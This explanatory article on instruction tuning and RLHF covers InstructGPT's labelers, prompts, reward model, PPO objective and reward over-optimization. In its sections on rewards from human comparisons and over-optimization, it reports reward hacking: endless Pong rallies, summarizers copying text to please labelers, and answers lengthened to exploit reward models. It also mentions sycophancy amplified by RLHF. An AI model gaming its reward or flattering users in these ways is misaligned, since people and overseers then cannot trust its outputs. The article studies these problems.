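# Instruction tuning from InstructGPT to Alpaca and after: human feedback, synthetic data and cheap instruction-following models

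## Why language models had to be taught to follow instructions

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a language model carry out requests stated in ordinary language. Without it, a model only continues the text it is given in a plausible way. OpenAI brought the technique to wide attention in January 2022 with InstructGPT, a set of models trained on answers and rankings from paid contractors. In 2023, a group at Stanford University reproduced much of the behavior for under $600 with Alpaca, a model trained on examples written by another language model.

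### Continuing a text and answering a request

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. Training on a huge body of text adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that really came next more probable. To write, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A model trained only this way is called a base model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented the best-known one, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), trained on 300 billion tokens.

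This procedure does not mark a request as something to answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, includes an example in which the prompt is one French sentence asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. InstructGPT wrote the story, in which a lost and exhausted frog jumps into a time machine. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior, but they did not select among the outputs. GPT-3 does the same in English. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it responds to a request to explain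 the moon landing to a six-year-old with further requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

GPT-3 did well here by the standard of its training, which was to predict the next word. On the web, a request for a short story about a frog probably appears in a list of writing exercises, so the most likely text to follow it is another exercise. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task".

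Language models have at least some ability to answer questions before they are trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a certain list does in a short program. The output they printed turns the question into a multiple-choice quiz, but they note that the model does answer it about half the time. Users learned to get answers more often by writing prompts that the answer would naturally continue. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the real question, while a zero-shot prompt has none.

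In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic placed a 4,600-word prompt before each exchange. It consisted of fourteen invented conversations between a person and an obliging assistant. An untuned model then behaved like the assistant, and it often avoided harmful behavior even though none of the conversations contained a refusal. But the long prompt made small models worse at other tasks. The researchers also doubted that prompting could make a model honest about itself, because the model might only imitate honest-sounding text, for instance by implying that it could book a flight.

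### Demonstrations and preferences

Fine-tuning makes such prompts unnecessary by training an existing model further on a much smaller, chosen body of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a good answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answers token by token, just as it earlier learned to reproduce web pages. Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. The people paid to write demonstrations or rank answers are called labelers, and a language model can do some of their work. When one model's outputs are used to train another, the first is called the teacher and the second the student.

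Training on demonstrations is the obvious first method, but it has known weaknesses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that imitation training does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so it may penalize an invented fact no more than an unexpected synonym. The model also learns to imitate poor demonstrations. For some tasks, nobody can demonstrate a good result, although almost anyone could recognize one.

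InstructGPT drew on two lines of research that dealt with different parts of this problem. One turned existing datasets into instructions and used only supervised fine-tuning. The other trained models on human comparisons.

### Public datasets rewritten as instructions

Researchers in natural language processing had many datasets with known answers, for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They usually trained a separate model for each. They then began to ask whether a model trained on many tasks, each described in plain words, could do a task it had not been trained on.

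In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) took task descriptions from the instructions that dataset builders had already written for crowdworkers, the online pieceworkers who produced the data. They extracted 61 small tasks with 193,000 examples from nine datasets, and put each set of instructions into a fixed format with a definition, things to avoid, and good and bad examples with reasons. This collection, Natural Instructions, took between 5 and 34 hours of curation per task. BART, a small language model, did 19% better on unseen tasks with the instructions than without them. It also kept improving as training tasks were added, but only when it was given instructions. People following the same instructions got more than 96% of a sample right, while the models stayed far below the paper's estimate of what was attainable.

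Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tried the idea on a much larger model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each by hand. A template turns a raw record into a request and its answer. For example, a movie review labeled "positive" becomes a question about the review's sentiment, followed by the answer. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a movie review. The team sorted the datasets into 12 clusters of similar tasks and left the entire cluster being tested out of the tuning data, so a model tested on translation had not been tuned on any translation tasks.

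The result, a 137-billion-parameter model named FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had solved examples in the prompt. That count uses the template that worked best on separate development data. Tuning helped on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little.

When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from the training data, or replaced them with just the task and dataset names, performance on unseen tasks fell substantially, so practice on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) deliberately took no position on whether the model understands the instructions in any richer sense.

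Sanh and colleagues trained their own model, T0, on prompts gathered through an open call. Thirty-six contributors in eight countries wrote prompts in whatever style they liked, and the collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. For example, an entailment record, which is a pair of sentences with a label, might become the question of whether one sentence is true if the other is, with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the answer. T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types it had not trained on. The researchers reported the median score across all wordings instead of the best score, and found that training on more wordings per dataset raised the median and reduced the variation between wordings.

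The results on model size seem to conflict. In the FLAN experiments, Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters and below worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity. Yet T0, at 11 billion, improved considerably, and so did BART, which has far fewer than 8 billion. The models and test set-ups differ in several ways, so the FLAN threshold is probably specific to those experiments.

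All three collections were also limited by their source material, because researchers tend to build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and short factual answers. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. When labelers judged answers to prompts from such customers, they preferred InstructGPT by a wide margin to versions of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN or T0 data.

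### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Open-ended writing has no single correct answer to check against, and robotics researchers had already faced a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Somebody has to write a formula for that reward, and nobody has a good one for a task like scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons instead. A labeler watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari video game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices. It scores each moment of a clip, and the wider the gap between two clips' total scores, the higher the probability it gives that a person will prefer the higher-scoring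 clip. The program controlling the robot trained to maximize the predicted score, while labelers compared new clips of its behavior.

With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward on the robot tasks. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, results ranged from failing the first level of Qbert to outperforming ordinary reinforcement learning in the racing game Enduro. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a skill with no ready reward formula, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They estimated that an Atari run required about $36 of human labor, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computing.

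A learned reward can also go wrong. When researchers gathered all comparisons at the start of training, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to endless rallies. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations, and their agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. They too ran into reward hacking, where a program collects a high predicted reward through unwanted behavior.

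*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Labelers read a passage from a book with four possible continuations and picked the happiest or, in another run, the most vividly descriptive. Five thousand such choices were enough to train a model whose continuations labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. A penalty for drifting from the original model, called the KL penalty, kept the text readable. Without it, the model produced strings of repeated upbeat words.

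Summaries went less well, because the model learned what the labelers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. After 60,000 comparisons it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers still preferred these extracts to summaries written by people, in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that labelers in a hurry had used copying as their test of accuracy, since it takes little time to check.

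An accident showed even more clearly how much the model depended on the instructions given to labelers. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that labelers would rate as badly as possible. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages. The researchers were asleep during the training run, and by the time they woke up and noticed the problem, the model was writing only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

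Stiennon and colleagues, several of them from the same team, put much of their effort into training the labelers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and tracking agreement. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, with supervised fine-tuning only, 43% of the time.

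Labelers preferred the feedback models' summaries partly because they were longer, and correcting for length lowered the models' preference scores by about five points. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to training on demonstrations, because the supervised model had learned from summaries that Reddit users happened to post. The team had already spent thousands of labeler hours on comparisons and lacked the resources to collect an equal quantity of high-quality demonstrations. The reward model was also reliable only under moderate optimization. When the researchers optimized hard against an early version, labelers liked the summaries less and less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment.

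### Helpful, honest and harmless

Judging a summary is fairly simple, but when an assistant takes any request, somebody has to decide what labelers should reward. Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant be helpful, honest and harmless, and OpenAI's team adopted this standard for InstructGPT. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest assistant gives accurate information, expresses confidence that matches how often it is right, and is open about its own abilities. A harmless assistant does not offend or discriminate, and it politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

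The paper concedes that all of this is partly subjective and that the three aims can conflict, since helping someone build a bomb would harm others. It also considers a fourth term, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as intended.

Doing what the user asks is thus only part of the standard, and it can conflict with the rest. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, but in the final evaluation they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Their models usually complied with requests even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. A base model is hard to use for harmful purposes because it may respond to a request with more requests. Instruction tuning makes the model easier to use for everyone, including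 people with bad intentions.

Wei and colleagues remarked that instruction-tuned models may require less data and expertise from users, which could increase both the benefits and the risks. Stiennon and colleagues warned that malicious actors could use human feedback to train a model to manipulate people. But in 2020, anyone copying their work needed a large staff of carefully supervised labelers. How much of that human work does instruction tuning require, and what happens once a few hundred dollars' worth of machine-written text can replace it?

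## The people and prompts behind InstructGPT

The dataset collected for InstructGPT was small compared with the web text used to train GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote roughly 13,000 demonstrations and ranked model answers to 33,000 prompts. The choice of contractors, prompts and instructions therefore mattered a good deal, and the paper by Ouyang and colleagues documents all three in unusual detail.

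### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on requests from real users, but GPT-3's customers rarely wrote instructions. A typical prompt was a numbered list with two baby names and a blank third entry for the model to fill in. So labelers wrote the first prompts themselves, in three styles. For plain prompts, they made up any tasks they liked, as long as the collection stayed varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction with several queries and answers, such as tweets marked positive or negative. For user-based prompts, they followed the uses people had described when applying for OpenAI's API, the service through which outside developers run its models. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeler first turned the applications into vague task descriptions.

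Supervised fine-tuning on this material produced the first InstructGPT model, which OpenAI released in beta in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for typing prompts directly to a model, and their prompts became the main source for training later versions. Each time customers switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI notified them that it might train on their prompts. The team did not use data from customers' finished products, because informed consent was harder to get there.

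The researchers then dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, took at most 200 from any one user, and filtered out training prompts that contained personal information. They also split the data by user, so that no one had prompts in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, a model could have scored well because it had trained on a customer's template that also appeared in the test.

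Labelers sorted the customers' prompts by use. Generation, meaning requests to write something new, made up 45.6%. Open question answering, where the prompt supplies no text to consult, made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. Classification, which is common in the public datasets, made up only 3.5%. A program identified about 96% of the data as English, but the true share is probably higher because the program made mistakes.

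The prompts went into three training sets:

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | An ordering of four to nine model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote almost nine tenths of the prompts for demonstrations, while customers supplied four fifths of the prompts for rankings. The labelers' share overstates how much they wrote, because the team made several training examples from a single few-shot instruction by changing which solved cases it included. The demonstrations were also short. Half of those answering labelers' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and all the demonstrations together, including those held back for validation, contain about 620,000 tokens, compared with the 300 billion used to train GPT-3.

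Ranking several answers to a prompt gives more comparisons than judging a single pair. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded roughly 200,000 pairs or more. The last set of prompts needed no human labels because a reward model trained on the rankings scored the answers.

### Choosing and instructing the labelers

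OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Because users' prompts could touch on sensitive subjects, candidates took a screening test. They flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, ranked model answers, and wrote replies to a few delicate prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The team asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The test favored people who already judged much as OpenAI's researchers did, since the rough threshold for flags and rankings was 75% agreement with the researchers' own. The researchers also graded the written replies from 1 to 7, with a rough threshold of 6, but the final choice of candidates was subjective.

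Once hired, a labeler rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as invented facts or harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the answers to the prompt, and ties were welcome. An early version of the form asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because labelers had to guess how somebody would use the text.

The labelers' instructions changed during the project. Under those for the final evaluation, a helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask and does not assume that "football" is the American game. A truthful answer corrects a false premise, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it is not enough to reply that the matter is unclear. For borderline cases, the instructions told labelers to imagine which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

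Labelers in that evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but they could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one like medicine, law or lending. In training, they had put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that changing this order would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests, and that the right refusals depend on the application. They also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests. The final scores therefore partly measure qualities that the training had ranked second.

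### How far the labelers agreed

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. These held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently did not make labelers more consistent with one another, though it had tested their agreement with the researchers instead.

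Two people who pick at random between two answers agree half the time, so 73% agreement is well above chance but far from unanimity. Its meaning depends on why people disagree. If each pair has one better answer and every labeler independently spots it with probability p, two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84, so each labeler would misjudge roughly one pair in six. But the agreement rate would be the same if everyone agreed on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the other 55% purely as a matter of taste. Asking more labelers about each pair would recover the better answer in the first case, but not for the pairs in the second case that are matters of taste, because they have no better answer.

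InstructGPT's data cannot show which account is closer to the truth because, to limit costs, most comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same data annotated several times to separate the effects of the items, the choice of annotators and the wording of the task. "Human preference" is therefore fairly precise when one response is clearly better, as when a story is compared with a list of writing assignments, but vague when the two are close.

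Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as those who had. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. So InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals. But both sets of labelers came from the same two vendors, so the results are weak evidence about people whom those vendors do not reach.

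### Whose preferences the model learned

The paper's section "Who are we aligning to?" begins with the labelers, 19 of whom filled in an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

The researchers also shaped the result by writing the instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges partly because they told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved.

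Customers influenced the models through the prompts they sent. Their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company may want a model that keeps users on its platform as long as possible, which the users may not want. Labelers could not correct for this because they could not see where an answer would be used. The customers were also not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group toward the company's networks. Everyone else whom the models might affect had no part in the process.

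Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that these were the right people to ask. They add that no model can match everyone's preferences at once, and that the average view may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority.

Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some of them base models and others tuned on human feedback, with people who had answered US opinion surveys. According to the summary in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the tuned models moved toward the views of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and reflected those of older and religious adults less. That roughly fits the age and schooling of OpenAI's labelers, but it does not prove that they caused the shift, because the instructions and the prompts could have had the same effect.

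A broader panel would not solve every problem, because some come from the comparison format itself. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a pairwise comparison does not record why someone preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether they were thinking of their own taste or the public good. Developers then average the choices into one reward model, which hides the conflicts between people. One remedy is to keep each person's judgment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset that at first contained only the mean score of five annotators. It now includes each annotator's score, so researchers can train reward models that represent a range of opinions.

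For most commercial models, developers publish too little for outsiders to examine these questions properly. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, audited the published documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All aimed at some version of helpful, harmless and truthful, but it was often unclear who had chosen these aims, and developers rarely said which should prevail in a conflict. They disclosed little about how they select and train annotators, and recent documents give less detail than older ones. The InstructGPT paper, by contrast, thanks its labelers by name. *Who Annotates in NLP?*, which covers papers from 2018 to 2025, finds that academic reporting has improved but still often omits annotators' pay, training and backgrounds.

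### Attempts to ask more people

Ouyang and colleagues suggested building models that different groups could steer toward their own values. This is one of three forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. In the other two, a model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question, or gives answers in the same proportions as a population does.

Companies have mostly tried consulting the public about a single set of default rules instead. In 2023 Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public contributed to the written principles used to train a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed as well as one trained on the company's own principles, or better, and written principles are easier for the public to debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

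OpenAI now has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI uses it in both training and evaluation. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their choices and wrote their own grading criteria. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

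The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model that did the ranking had learned from human preference data, which may have biased its interpretation of the document toward popular answers. OpenAI also selected the prompts and required participants to read English. The exercise drew on far more people than InstructGPT did, but OpenAI still decided what to do with their views. It adopted some of the changes their responses suggested, deferred or rejected others, and did not check the final proposals with the participants.

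### The market for human judgment in 2025 and 2026

Commercial demand has moved from general contractors toward specialists. As models improved, laypeople could no longer reliably tell a good legal memo or diagnosis from a merely plausible one. Mercor, a start-up that began by matching engineers with employers, now hires consultants, lawyers, bankers and doctors to write tests and rubrics (Fortune, 2025). A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, and developers can also turn it into an automatic reward. It includes some of the reasons for a judgment that a simple comparison of answers leaves out, although those reasons reflect the views of a particular expert.

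Pay for AI training work varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, which is the top of the market. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open positions from 60 platforms, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the site's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another. These advertised rates do not show how many hours of work people get.

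The InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey mostly enjoyed the work and considered the pay fair, though some found it repetitive. US data workers elsewhere in the industry give harsher accounts in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, describing low wages, unpaid training, waiting for tasks and a lack of benefits. In a 2026 Verge feature excerpted by Longreads, Josh Dzieza argues that even the better-paid jobs last only until models can imitate the skill involved, and that people take years to acquire a new one.

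## How rankings become a reward and the reward trains the model

InstructGPT's training had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations produced a model that answers requests. A reward model then learned to predict the labelers' rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the answering model so that the reward model gave its answers higher scores.

### Imitating the demonstrations

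Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training on web text. For each token of a labeler's answer, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and training lowers the average. Ouyang and colleagues went through their demonstrations 16 times, although the loss on demonstrations held back from training stopped improving after the first pass. This usually indicates overfitting, where a model memorizes its examples instead of learning what they have in common, and developers often stop then. The team continued because further training still improved the labelers' ratings and the reward model's scores.

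A likely reason is that the two measures test different things. The held-out loss depends on how much probability the model gives to one labeler's exact wording. A model that has become too sure of its own phrasing does badly, since the loss on a token rises from 2.3 to 4.6 when its probability drops from 10% to 1%. Labelers see only the answer the model writes, which can be good even if it is worded differently.

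Reinforcement learning started from a different model, trained on only two passes through the demonstrations. Text from GPT-3's original training set made up 10% of its fine-tuning data. The models trained for 16 passes served as the baseline in later comparisons.

Some supervised training has to come first because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, demonstrated this by rewarding models only when they produced one particular movie quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after 40 steps without progress, but a smaller one that began at about 0.5% never did. Partial credit for near misses could teach even behavior that a model almost never showed at first. A reward model's graded scores work more like partial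 credit, but a base model that responds to requests with more requests would still be a poor starting point.

### Turning rankings into scores

InstructGPT's reward model is a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single score for a prompt and its answer, instead of a score for every possible next token. A 175-billion-parameter version might have predicted rankings better, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning with it would have taken much more compute.

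A ranking gives the order of the answers but no numbers. To get numbers, the researchers used the same rule as the earlier work on robots and Atari games, in which the gap between two scores sets the predicted preference:

P(labeler prefers y_w to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler preferred (the winner), y_l is the other one (the loser), and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model and have used it for paired comparisons since 1952. The loss for one prompt is the mean of −log of this probability over all pairs of its K ranked answers:

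loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1, so the reward model gives the labeler's choice a 73% probability, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 50% and the loss 0.69. If they were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other, and it pushes harder when the prediction is worse. The push equals 1 minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.27 when the gap is 1 and 0.73 when the gap is −1.

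Each of the K answers pairs with K − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives K(K − 1)/2, or 6 to 36 pairs per prompt for four to nine answers. With nine answers, each one appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the same answer could contribute to up to eight separate updates in a single pass, and the reward model overfitted. Keeping all pairs from a prompt in the same batch prevented this. It also reduced computation, since the model scores each answer once and reuses the score in every pair. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs gives a prompt with nine answers the same weight as a prompt with four.

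The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons can't show whether a poem that scores 1.2 is better than a recipe that scores 0.8.

### Training on the scores

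In each cycle of reinforcement learning, the model answers a random customer prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the answering model's parameters. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is designed to change the model in small steps. Another 6-billion-parameter network predicts how much reward to expect. PPO makes the tokens of an answer more probable if the answer earns more reward than predicted and less probable if it earns less. A clip ratio of 0.2 removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates.

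The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, has three terms:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

E stands for an average. The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's answers y, and the second is over passages z from GPT-3's original training text. π_RL is the probability of a text under the model being trained, and π_SFT is its probability under the supervised model that training started from.

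The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score. The next is the KL penalty, which grows as the model favors answers to which the supervised model gave low probability. The log ratio, averaged over the model's own answers, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Its strength, β, was 0.02. Among the values tested, labelers' ratings were highest at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

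The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Without it, PPO caused an alignment tax, meaning the model got worse at other tasks. Setting β to 2, a hundred times its normal value, did not fix this, probably because that penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts and does little to preserve skills that those prompts do not exercise. The pretraining term worked better, and a coefficient γ of 27.8 suited models of all sizes. The paper calls models trained with this term PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to them.

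Suppose a 50-token answer scores 1.5, and the model in training gives each token 1.5 times the probability that the supervised model gave it. The log ratio is 50 × log 1.5, or about 20.3, so the penalty is 0.02 × 20.3 ≈ 0.41 and the net reward is about 1.09. Another 50-token answer scores only 1.3, but each of its tokens is just 1.1 times as probable as under the supervised model. Its penalty is about 0.10, so its net reward is about 1.20, higher than the first answer's. The pretraining term can outweigh either net reward. If the average log-probability of the web passages falls by 0.05, which makes a passage roughly 5% less probable, the objective falls by 27.8 × 0.05 = 1.39.

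Without the pretraining term, the problem has an exact solution, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses as the starting point of its analysis. The ideal model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Reinforcement learning therefore shifts probability among answers that the starting model could already write. A β of 0.02 is a mild constraint, because if one answer scores just 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e^5, or about 148. A model trained all the way to this optimum would choose answers almost entirely by their reward scores, so it also matters when training stops. OpenAI stopped after 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts.

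### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and optimizing a language model too hard against it exploits its errors. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that labelers liked summaries less when they were over-optimized, but measuring the effect precisely takes a very large number of human judgments. So Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized a language model against each smaller reward model, using both PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest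 score.

The small reward model's score, called the proxy, kept rising. The true score rose with it at first, then leveled off and fell. Two formulas fit the true score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: true score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast the true score climbs at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it also held at n = 60,000.

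Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those on which the reward model trained. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. The researchers had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, high-scoring answers owe their scores partly to luck. In the simple cases the researchers analyzed, this makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy, but it never drops.

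Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from the training because it started out better, but it did not over-optimize more.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was less useful than its role in InstructGPT suggests. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. This is compatible with the poor ratings that Ouyang and colleagues got with no penalty (β = 0), because they trained for a fixed number of answers, and a model without a penalty moves further from the starting model in that time. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

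Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference data without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods.

How far a model can safely move depends on how much preference data was used to train the reward model. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The smaller quantity sets the limit, so developers should increase K in proportion to log M. A smaller K forgoes some improvement, while a larger one risks over-optimization. The rule also implies that returns from extra comparisons diminish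 quickly. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum improvement by only about 41%.

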